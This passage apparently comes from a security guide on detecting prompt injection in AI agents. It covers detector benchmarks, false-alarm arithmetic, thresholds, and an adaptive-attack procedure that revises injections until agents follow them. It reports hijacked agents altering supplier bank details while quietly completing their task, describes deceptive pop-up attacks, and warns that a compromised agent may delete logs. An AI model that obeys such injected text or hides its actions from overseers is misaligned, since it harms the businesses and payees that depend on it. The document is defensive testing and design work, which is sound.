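| BrowseSafe-Guard, text version | 98.3 / 1.4% | 93.3 / 7.4% | 93.0 / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 / 14.3% | 91.3 / 15.1% | 91.6 / 13.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, answered pages only | 90.4 / 6.5% | 88.6 / 8.5% | 88.5 / 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 / 21.0% | 89.0 / 21.2% | 89.7 / 19.1% |
| Jev 1.13 | 89.2 / 13.7% | 87.0 / 12.2% | 89.1 / 12.1% |
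| Qwen 3.7 Max | 89.0 / 19.7% | 89.3 / 15.4% | 88.7 / 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 / 22.7% | 90.1 / 19.2% | 90.7 / 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 / 25.3% | 89.5 / 21.0% | 87.4 / 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 / 4.0% | 84.9 / 3.8% | 84.4 / 4.8% |

The other eight models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 30B-A3B, Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 8B. None had an F1 above 84. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests.

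Detectors with similar F1 scores can perform very differently in practice. On HTML, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have F1 scores less than three points apart, but GPT-5.5 caught about 98% of the attacks and Opus 5.5 caught about 80%. GPT-5.5 also flagged five times as many harmless pages.

On screenshots, the researchers tested only their own detector and four smaller models. The test has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, so the true-positive rate follows from the reported accuracy and false-positive rate:

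TPR = 2 × accuracy − 1 + FPR

For BrowseSafe-Guard, this gives 2 × 0.9336 − 1 + 0.0608 = 0.928, or 92.8%.

| Screenshot detector | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshot version | 93.3 | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7 | 83% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.8 | 64% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 25% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | 34.5 | 23% | 12.5% |

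A model that detects injections well in text may detect them poorly in images. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78 on the accessibility tree to 38 on screenshots, while Flash-Lite's fell only from 83 to 79.

Even switching between the three text views changed which attacks a detector caught. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single view, but 88% when a flag in any of the three views counted as a detection. Checking extra views also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

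Four features of the benchmark limit what these scores mean:

- **Perplexity built both the benchmark and the detector that leads it.** BrowseSafe-Guard trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, while the general-purpose models had no such preparation.
- **Other models chose the attacks.** A classifier had first flagged just over half of the 1.15 million candidate pages, and most of the others matched a list of suspicious phrases. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then voted twice each, and a page needed four of the six votes. Attacks that these models don't recognise are therefore missing, which particularly favours GPT-5.5, since it also took the test.
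- **Every injection had to appear in all four views.** This excludes instructions that exist only in a photograph, as well as attacks that use altered pixels.
- **About 96% of the injections are explicitly worded.** WAInjectBench suggests that detectors would do much worse on the subtler kind.

The false-positive rates also depend heavily on the prompt. While building the benchmark, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to check that every clean page looked harmless in all four views. With the test's detection prompt, the same model flagged 21 to 28% of those pages.

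### Why a good score may not hold elsewhere

Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small text classifier, shows how much the choice of test matters. These results are for its larger version:

| Test | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo: simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tools | 69% |
| τ-bench: simulated customer-service tools | 58% |
| BIPIA: emails, tables and code | 10% |
| WAInjectBench: text from web pages and messages | 9% |
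| WARD's own test: web pages | 9% |
| WARD's version of Pop-up | 0.3% |

The top three figures come from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026, not the Liu who led WAInjectBench). They use a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs, while the other figures use the detector's standard settings.

Liu tested fifteen detectors on the tool outputs that an agent would read. To get outputs that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task without a model. Liu then added injections to the data, reran the calls, and counted any output that changed as an attack.

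PIGuard, another small classifier, caught 95% of attacks in BIPIA but 2% in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. The data also included 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu later inserted into τ-bench, but only in short prompts. This didn't help PIGuard detect them within tool outputs, where it caught 52% of the attacks with those instructions and 56% of those with new ones. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on instructions inside documents and tool outputs, caught 82% in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench, with almost no false alarms. Detectors seem to need training examples that look like the agent's real inputs, not just a list of known attack phrases.

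Testing a detector on an injection without the surrounding content can also mislead. Prompt Guard 2 caught every explicit EIA text when Liu and colleagues gave it only the injected passage, but it caught under 1% of EIA attacks in WARD's tests. The samples weren't identical, but a likely reason for the gap is that the passage was harder to find within a full page. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) argues that tests should keep each injected instruction inside its host document, because that is how the attack reaches a real system.

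Perplexity's earlier detector, also called BrowseSafe, did badly on some outside tests too. Perplexity said it caught 91% of attacks, The Decoder reported in December 2025. In WARD's tests, it caught 95% of EIA attacks and 67% of WASP attacks, but only 19% of attacks in the main test set and none of the pop-ups. It reads only text, so it could not have caught instructions that appeared only in screenshots.

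Cao and colleagues' detector, WARD, caught every attack in all four outside collections, but six months later it failed on a new kind of pop-up. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices, such as "Your session has expired", with a button that led to the attacker's page or started a download. Against an agent that worked from screenshots, 92.0% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and 91.5% succeeded with the larger version of WARD.

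Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on these pop-ups. The new version stopped every attack, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups in screenshots, up from 1.1%. For an agent that also received page elements, the figure rose from 1.1% to 77%. The retrained detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. A detector that receives only the screenshot cannot distinguish a real sign-in notice from a false one that looks identical.

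### What a 6% false-positive rate means when attacks are rare

Benchmarks usually contain about as many attacks as harmless inputs, but an agent at work meets far fewer attacks. If a share *p* of its inputs are attacks, the share of alerts that are real is:

precision = TPR × p / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

Suppose an agent views 100,000 screenshots, of which 100 contain an attack. With the BrowseSafe-Guard screenshot detector, the calculation is:

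- attacks caught: 100 × 0.928 = 93
- false alarms: 99,900 × 0.0608 = 6,074
- share of alerts that are real: 93 / (93 + 6,074) = 1.5%

A reviewer would therefore open about 65 false alarms for each real attack. The result depends strongly on how common attacks are:

| Attacks per 100,000 screenshots | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 928 | 6,019 | 13.4% |
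| 100 | 93 | 6,074 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 6,080 | 0.01% |

The top row matches the share of résumés with hidden injections in the hireEZ study, and the bottom row matches the eight affected pages per million addresses that Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang found. The rate for an accounts-payable mailbox is probably between the two.

Improving the true-positive rate barely changes these percentages. Even if the detector caught every attack, only 1.6% of alerts in the middle row would be real. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the share to 48% if the detector still caught 93% of attacks.

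### How false alarms add up over a task

An agent may view 20 screenshots while completing one task. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on 20 harmless screenshots is:

1 − (1 − 0.0608)²⁰ = 71%

To keep that chance below 5%, the false-positive rate per screenshot would have to be about 0.26% or less.

False alarms also add up within a page. In Liu and colleagues' example, a detector that flags 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports flags about 15.5% of pages.

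A detector's errors often aren't independent. If it wrongly flags one page of a website, it may flag the next for the same reason. In AgentDojo, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, and tasks had an average of 3.5 outputs each. If errors were independent, about 70% of tasks would contain a false alarm, but Liu counted 60%. When errors cluster, fewer tasks contain false alarms, but the same supplier's website may trigger one every month.

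Ordinary content can cause these false alarms. For example, AgentDojo's banking tool returned a message saying only that the user's password had been updated, and PIGuard gave it the highest possible attack score.

The effect of an alarm depends partly on whether the agent can continue. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the harness replaced each flagged page with a notice and let the agent carry on. The detector flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. Nearly every false alarm seems to have made a task fail, presumably because the agent needed the page that had been replaced.

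Cao and colleagues ran detectors alongside a GPT-4o agent on about 800 harmless web tasks totaling 7,605 steps. The larger version of WARD flagged 0.25% of steps and reduced the agent's performance by 0.25%. A competing detector, WebAgentGuard-8b, flagged 13.1% and reduced performance by 7.9%. WARD's false-positive rate would be low enough for the 20-screenshot task above, although the retraining experiment shows how quickly that rate can change.

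### Where to set the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates a detector's ability to rank attacks above harmless inputs from the quality of its decisions to allow or block. A company relies on those decisions, so it should compare detectors by how many attacks they catch at a false-positive rate it can tolerate.

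Chen and colleagues report two thresholds for their text detector. On Markdown pages, the standard threshold catches about 94% of attacks and flags 7.4% of harmless pages. The stricter one catches about 84% and flags 0.88%. If 100 of 100,000 pages contained attacks, the standard threshold would catch about ten more than the stricter one but raise about 6,500 more false alarms, or roughly 630 for each extra attack caught.

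If checking an alert takes two minutes, catching each of those extra attacks takes about 21 hours of work. This could be worthwhile if the attack would otherwise divert a large payment. It is much harder to justify if the company already compares every account number with a protected supplier record, because that comparison would stop many of the same payments.

The same company can use different thresholds for different content. The invoice agent could use the lower threshold for the few emails and attachments that lead directly to a payment, and the higher one for general web pages.

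Sometimes no threshold gives a detector both high accuracy and few false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested text detectors on harmless prompts about security and similar subjects. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on its usual test, yet it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that came from public sources. None of the three detectors they had trained themselves reached an F1 of 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of those prompts, at any threshold. The prompts were deliberately difficult, but an agent that handles security reports or technical support would read plenty of similar text.

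Shire and Kim also trained one of their detectors five times, changing only the random starting conditions. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A company therefore needs to set the threshold again whenever the vendor updates the detector, even if the update seems minor.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes a large sample. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless inputs, its true false-positive rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.25% therefore takes about 1,200 harmless screenshots with no false alarms. An agent that views 200 screenshots a day would produce that many in six days, but repeated views of the same page add little evidence.

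Liu's results suggest that it is worth measuring detectors' false alarms on an agent's own tool outputs. Detectors that raised many false alarms in one agent benchmark usually did so in the other, while the rankings for catching attacks changed considerably. False alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to the rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. A company can run the invoice agent's normal tool calls on data it knows to be clean, then count how many outputs each detector flags and how many tasks those flags would stop.

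### Whether to combine detectors

Combining detectors helps when each catches attacks that the others miss and none of them raises many false alarms. The image detectors in WAInjectBench don't meet the second condition. If 100 of 100,000 images were attacks, in the same mix as in the benchmark, GPT-4o alone would catch 38 and raise about 210 false alarms. Flagging every image that any detector flagged would catch 50 and raise about 13,800, which is more than 1,100 extra false alarms for each additional attack caught.

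Liu and colleagues also tried a majority vote among the detectors. It eliminated false alarms on their harmless images but caught only 1.2% of attacks, because GPT-4o was usually right when the other detectors were wrong, and they outvoted it.

Combining detectors can produce too many false alarms even when each has a moderate false-positive rate. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a public contest to attack an email assistant, reports tests of the contest's defences on 1,000 ordinary business emails. A text classifier flagged none, two detectors that examine a model's internal activity flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and a prompted model flagged 5.0%. An assistant that blocked any email flagged by at least one of them would block between 5.7% and 14.7% of these ordinary emails, depending on how much the errors overlapped.

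The most useful combination is probably one text detector and one screenshot detector, each with a low false-positive rate. In WAInjectBench, the text detector PromptArmor flagged 0.1% of harmless samples, and GPT-4o, used as a screenshot detector, flagged 0.2%. GPT-4o caught most of the pop-ups that PromptArmor missed. PromptArmor caught 40% of the captions with explicit instructions, and GPT-4o missed nearly all of the photos those captions came from. Neither detector solves the problem of altered pixels that produce no words.

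Before adding a second detector, a company can compare it with lowering the threshold on the detector it already has. If lowering the threshold causes fewer extra false alarms for each extra attack caught, the second detector isn't worth adding.

### When to run a cheap detector first

BrowseSafe-Guard's text version costs $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the leading general-purpose models. A company can therefore afford to run it on every page and send only the pages it flags to a large model. This table applies the reported rates for Markdown to 100,000 pages with 100 attacks, and assumes that the two detectors make independent errors. The costs for GPT-6 Astra use the price range for all the leading models.

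| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector, standard threshold | 94 | 7,393 | $18 |
| Small detector, strict threshold | 84 | 879 | $18 |
| Small detector, then GPT-6 Astra on its alerts | 91 | 1,116 | $160–1,370 |
| GPT-6 Astra on every page | 97 | 15,085 | $1,895–18,061 |

Running GPT-6 Astra on every page catches the most attacks, but its false alarms would take far more time to review than those of any other arrangement. Using it only to check the small detector's alerts removes most of the false alarms but also dismisses about three real attacks. It may remove fewer false alarms in practice, because a help page full of commands could mislead both detectors.

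The expensive second detector can't catch an attack that the small detector doesn't send to it. One remedy is to send it uncertain cases as well as alerts. Perplexity's first BrowseSafe design did this with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the second detector, according to *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents*. But *Confidently Wrong* describes detectors that give a real attack a very low score, so the system treats it as clearly safe and never sends it to the second detector.

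What the harness escalates should therefore also depend on what the agent can do next. If an email could lead to a payment, the harness should send it to both detectors, even if the small one scores it as harmless. For ten scanned invoices a day, even the most expensive model would add only about $54 a month at the prices above, although scanned images may cost more than text.

### How much delay the task can bear

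A person waiting for an answer notices every extra second. Du and colleagues cite research which found that responses slower than four seconds significantly worsen the experience of using an agent. Detection takes up very different shares of that time. If each check has to finish before the agent continues, the delays add up over a task:

| Detector | Time per screenshot | Time over 20 screenshots |
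|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshot version | 0.18 seconds | 4 seconds |
| SnapGuard | 1.81 seconds | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 14.50 seconds | 4 minutes 50 seconds |

The times come from different computers and services, so small differences would mean little, but these are large.

A harness can reduce the delay by running the detector while the agent's model chooses its next action. Cao and colleagues did this, and on their hardware WARD always finished before the agent's model, so it added no waiting time. The harness still has to hold the proposed action until the detector finishes, so if the detector is slower than the model, the user waits only for the difference.

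No one is waiting for an invoice agent that works overnight, so it could take 15 seconds to check each invoice. Checking ten would add two and a half minutes, which doesn't matter for a payment due next week. A browser assistant that answers questions while someone waits needs the fast detector on every page, but it can use the slower one before it submits a form, sends a message or spends money.

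## Testing against attackers who adapt

Most benchmarks use fixed attacks, meaning that nobody revises an injection after a detector flags it or an agent ignores it. A real attacker can send a second email if the first fails, and can often practise beforehand because anyone can buy access to the same model. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the agent or its defences behaved.

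According to Chen and colleagues' summary, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that a defence can withstand fixed attack text and still fail against an attacker who adapts. PromptArmor caught 70% of one set of forum injections, and 36% after Liu and colleagues rewrote them by hand. However, their main results put the detection rate before the rewrite at 61%.

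### Revising real injections against seven agents

Chen and colleagues measured the difference with BrowseSafe-Adapt, a program that revises the injections in BrowseSafe++. They chose 1,024 tasks and tested seven agents on each, allowing up to 64 attempts per task. Each attempt had four stages:

1. The program restored a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own pages, tools, files, messages and invented private data, to the same starting state.
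2. It put the injection into a web page in Markdown form and ran the agent on the user's task.
3. A verifier checked whether the agent had met the attacker's goal, which the researchers had fixed beforehand. It checked changes to the sandbox directly and used a model to judge the agent's answer.
4. If the attack had failed, one model examined what the agent had done and another revised the injection. The revision could change the injection's wording, format or position, but not the user's request or the rest of the page.

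The search stopped at the first success. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the attack succeeded. The last two columns separate goals that only affected the agent's answer from goals that required changing something, such as a file, a message or a setting.

| Agent's model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Answer-only goals | Goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
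| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

Agents' results on the original injections barely predicted how well they would resist adaptive attacks. Kimi K2 was among the three best models on the original injections but the worst after they were revised. Sonnet 5 did worse than Kimi K2 on the original injections but resisted adaptive attacks far better than any other model.

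For the invoice agent, the last column matters most, because a changed bank record does more damage than a strange summary. Even Sonnet 5 failed about one in 13 of these tasks.

The rise from the second column to the third comes from both more attempts and better text. If an unchanged injection had an independent 2% chance of working each time, it would succeed at least once in 64 attempts 73% of the time. Repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent in practice, so the effect of the extra attempts is probably smaller. A test can measure that effect by replaying the original injection as many times as it tries revised ones.

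The simulated attacker also had a full record of what the agent did. A stranger who emails the invoice agent might see only a reply, or nothing at all, though an attacker could set up a similar agent and practise with the same kind of record. But a skilled person might write better attacks than the three models did. The percentages are therefore not a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed.

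In 284 of the tasks, or 28%, the search succeeded against all seven agents. Each agent faced its own series of revisions, so the text that succeeded may have differed between agents. The result suggests that some tasks are easy to attack whichever model a company chooses.

### Adding a detector to one agent

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page before the agent read it. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, which would look like strong protection in a benchmark.

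| Measure | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Success within 64 attempts, for goals that change something | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Average number of attempts, counting a failed search as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |

The detector reduced the number of successful attacks by nearly a quarter when attackers had up to eight attempts, but by only a tenth when they had up to 64. It mainly slowed attackers down. This is of some use if attackers have to practise on the company's own agent, because each blocked page alerts the company, but attackers who practise elsewhere trigger no alerts.

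Of the 862 attacks that succeeded despite the detector, 848 were on pages it had let through as clean. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page. Some of these attackers wanted only to disrupt the user's task, and blocking a page can do that.

The user would often have noticed nothing, because in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also finished the legitimate task. For example, an invoice agent could pay the right invoice and report that it had done so, but also change another supplier's account number. A test that checks only whether the agent completed its work would count this as a pass.

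### Detecting an injection and still following it

Chen and colleagues found, in 11,035 cases across fifteen models, that the models had separately flagged 74% of the injections they followed. The models read the original injections in Markdown pages and could open web addresses, send emails, submit forms and save notes while working on a task.

The rate at which models both flagged and followed an injection varied widely:

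| Model | Attacked pages it flagged but also followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.7% |

These percentages measure influence more than damage, because the judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including an attempted tool call or a change in the answer's format. The agents were also instructed to finish the work without pausing for confirmation. Both factors help to explain why Sonnet 5 followed so many injections here, while the original injections achieved the attacker's whole goal in only 2% of its tasks in the adaptive test.

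On average, the fifteen models flagged roughly 78% of all attacked Markdown pages, so they flagged the injections they followed (74%) almost as often as the rest. The comparison is rough, because models that followed many injections count more heavily in the 74%, but it gives little sign that being able to recognise an injection helps a model resist it. A likely reason is that the detection prompt tells the model to judge the page, while the task prompt tells it to get the work done.

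A company can still use one model as both agent and detector if it makes two separate requests. In the first, the model receives the page and the detection prompt but no tools. The harness then withholds the page if the model flags it. Adding "watch out for injections" to the agent's own instructions is not equivalent, because the model would then have to detect the attack and carry out the task in the same request.

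This arrangement would have stopped many of the injections that the models followed, though each model would also have raised false alarms. It works better for some models than for others. Llama 3.1 8B both missed and followed the injection on 19% of attacked pages, so it needs a different model as its detector.

An adaptive attacker has to find text that passes the detector and still influences the agent. If the detector and the agent are the same model, the attacker needs only that model to practise on. Using a different model as the detector might make this harder, but most attacks still got past BrowseSafe-Guard, which is a different model from the agent it protected.

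### What developers publish about their own models

Developers' published results are hard to compare because their tests differ in which parts of an agent they cover and how many attempts they allow. VentureBeat compared four companies' documents in June 2026:

| Developer and model | Injection test | What it covers | Attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | A benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, an attack tool called Shade, and 129 browser environments | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser use | 1, 10 and 100 on the benchmark; 1 and 200 for coding and computer use |
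| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Its own test with known attacks | Connectors, which link the model to outside services | A single score |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None published | None | None |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | Simulated agent tasks | No results for repeated attempts |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since then.

Attackers can succeed much more often when they get repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without safeguards.

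If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 78.6% after about eight attempts, not 200. Some of the test cases were evidently much harder to attack than others. A company therefore can't use the average for a single attempt to predict how its own agent would fare after many attempts.

Results for a single model can also differ because of what each test counts. Three results for Claude Opus 5 show this:

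- No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder.
- On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.
- In the Claude in Chrome test, the 3.8% success rate without additional safeguards counted only attacks that reached the model.

Anthropic describes resistance to injection as Opus 5's largest gain in agent safety, across coding, computer use and browser use. The results support a real improvement, but zero successful attacks in 129 independent scenarios is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%.

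Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. The newer model on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page has its own system card, and a company that upgrades shouldn't assume the earlier results still apply.

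OpenAI's results show why a buyer should check how the attacks in a test reached the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The second result is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' invoices. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a buyer can't tell from that comparison how often attacks still succeed.

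Test results also depend on which safeguards are in place. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. It reported separate results for the model alone, the model with the old safeguards, and the model with improved ones. The results with the current safeguards are the most relevant for a company that uses the extension. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get those safeguards, so the results for the model alone are a better guide.

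Anthropic also tested Sonnet 5 against adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and browser use, and ran a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the seven agents in BrowseSafe-Adapt but still failed in 31% of tasks. A developer's test can help a company choose a model, but it can't cover that company's own tools, documents and permissions.

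### A test for the invoice agent

A company can adapt the BrowseSafe-Adapt procedure to its own agent:

1. **Define the harmful outcomes.** The worst results in the threat table are a good starting point. Each needs a check that leaves no room for argument, such as "the account number in the supplier record has changed" or "a message containing invoice data has left the sandbox". The testers should also record partial successes.

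2. **Run the whole agent in a sandbox.** The copy should have the same model version, instructions, tools, file conversions, detectors and approval steps as the working agent. It should use invented suppliers and a payment system that moves no money, and it should have no connection to real mailboxes or websites.

3. **Start from observed attacks.** These can come from the company's own blocked emails and from published collections. The testers should place each one in a realistic email, invoice or web page.

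4. **Decide what the attacker can change and learn.** Someone who sends an invoice can change the email and its attachment but not the supplier record. One round of tests can give the attacker only the replies that a real sender would receive. Another can provide the agent's full record, to represent an attacker who has practised on a similar system.

5. **Fix the number of revisions.** The limit should be the same for every version of the agent, and the testers should reset everything between attempts, including saved notes. They should also replay the original attack the same number of times.

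6. **Repeat the test with each safeguard on and off.** The testers should run harmless tasks too, and count how many the safeguards interrupt.

7. **Rerun the successful attacks.** An agent may act differently on the same input, so an attack that worked once might work every time or hardly ever again.

8. **Report success by number of attempts and type of harm.** The invented results below cover 40 test cases for each outcome:

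| Outcome | 1 attempt | Within 8 | Within 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank details changed | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Payment sent to an unknown account | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Invoice data sent outside the company | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| False payment rule saved in the agent's notes | 2 | 11 | 21 |

A single overall percentage would hide that the agent's notes are its weakest point. Bank details would look safe from the first column alone, but even with no successful attacks in 40 cases, the true success rate could be as high as about 7.5%.

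After fixing a weakness, the company should test with attacks and harmless documents it didn't use to make the fix. Otherwise it could miss a side effect like the false alarms that followed WARD's retraining. The company should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, a detector or the way it converts files.

### Including images

BrowseSafe-Adapt revised text in Markdown pages, so its results don't show how well the seven agents would resist hostile images. The invoice agent needs separate image tests, because it reads scanned invoices and screenshots.

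Each test image should arrive by a route that a stranger could use, such as an email attachment or a photo on a supplier's website. The harness should then resize and convert it as usual, and the testers should save the exact picture that the model received. If the instructions disappeared during conversion, the failed attack doesn't show whether the model would have resisted them, and they might reach it after the next software update.

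The tests should include plainly written instructions, text that a person would overlook, and text that becomes legible only after resizing. As with text attacks, the testers can revise the image after each failure, up to the same limit. The tests should also include an invoice with a false account number but no instruction.

Testing an agent against images with altered pixels requires specialists. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the testers should assume that the attacker has the weights and knows about any detector or image cleaning. If the model is closed, they can use images made with related public models, but a low attack success rate would be only weak evidence of safety.

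A company can also test the same harmful goal in an email's text, a scanned page and a screenshot. If the attack fails as text but works in the scan, the company knows its image checks need attention first.

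## Acting on an alert and limiting what a missed attack can do

When a detector flags something, the harness has to respond. Its response can range from removing one passage from a page to shutting down the agent.

### Responses to an alert

| Response | What the harness does | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspect region | Blanks out a passage or part of an image, and marks the gap | The agent loses a detail it may need |
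| Continue without the source | Withholds the whole page, email or file | The task may fail, or the agent may turn to a worse source |
| Withdraw risky tools | Blocks payments, edits, outgoing messages and new web addresses for the rest of the session | A person has to finish the work |
| Ask the user | Holds one action until a person approves it | A few minutes, and perhaps less care over the next request |
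| Stop | Ends the task, cancels the agent's credentials and holds its pending payments | All unfinished work waits |

Removing a region works best for text, because the detector can often find exactly where the suspect passage begins and ends. In a screenshot, the detector may mark the wrong place, and an image with altered pixels may have no separate region to remove. If the model has already read the content, the harness should also go back to the last step before the content arrived. Otherwise, the instruction may remain in the model's own replies.

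Withdrawing an agent's tools is a useful compromise because the agent can still read and draft. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. By default, agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

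The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. The harness should write the approval request itself, using facts such as the old and new account numbers, because a hijacked model could give a convincing false explanation. Requests also need to be rare. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without checking.

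The right response depends on how likely the alert is to be real and what the agent could do next. Suppose 1.5% of alerts are real, as in the earlier screenshot example, and a successful attack would cost the company $20,000. A response that prevents the attack then saves an average of $300 per alert. A two-minute check costs a dollar or two, so it is worthwhile. Stopping an overnight run might cost $500 in late fees and staff time, so it is worthwhile only if at least 2.5% of such alerts are real.

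For the invoice agent, the rules could look like this:

| What the agent could do next | Low-confidence alert | High-confidence alert |
|---|---|---|
| Read or summarise | Log the alert and continue | Continue without the source |
| Save a note or edit a draft | Continue without the source | Withdraw tools that save or edit |
| Pay, change a record or send data outside | Ask a person | Stop |

An attacker can also exploit these rules by sending content meant to trigger alerts. If one flagged email stops the whole agent, anyone who knows the mailbox's address can delay the company's payments. The harness should therefore stop only the affected invoice, unless the agent has already tried to do something harmful.

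### What to keep for an investigation

The inspection log described earlier records the detector's checks and decisions, but an investigator also needs to know what the model received and did. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests this may mean logging the model's full input and output, tool use and API calls. Attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so failed calls can give an early warning.

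The company should keep both the original image and the exact file the model received after any cropping, resizing or compression. An investigator who opens only the original may see a harmless picture, because the hostile words may have appeared only when the harness shrank it. Recreating the smaller copy later may not work if the resizing software has changed. For an agent that clicks on a screen, the company should also log the coordinates of each click, so that an investigator can match the click to a button in the saved screenshot.

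The record should include actions the harness blocked, the agent's saved notes at the time, and what any human approver saw. Once someone reports a suspicious payment, the company should pause the routine deletion of that task's stored content. It can then use the file's fingerprint to find other tasks that read the same file.

A hijacked agent might try to remove the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person reviews it.

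### Limiting the agent's authority

If the detector misses an attack, the damage depends on what the agent can do. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that an attacker with a prompt injection can make an agent do anything its user could ask it to do.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. David C passes on a simple version for language models: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the accounts department can't edit supplier records, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

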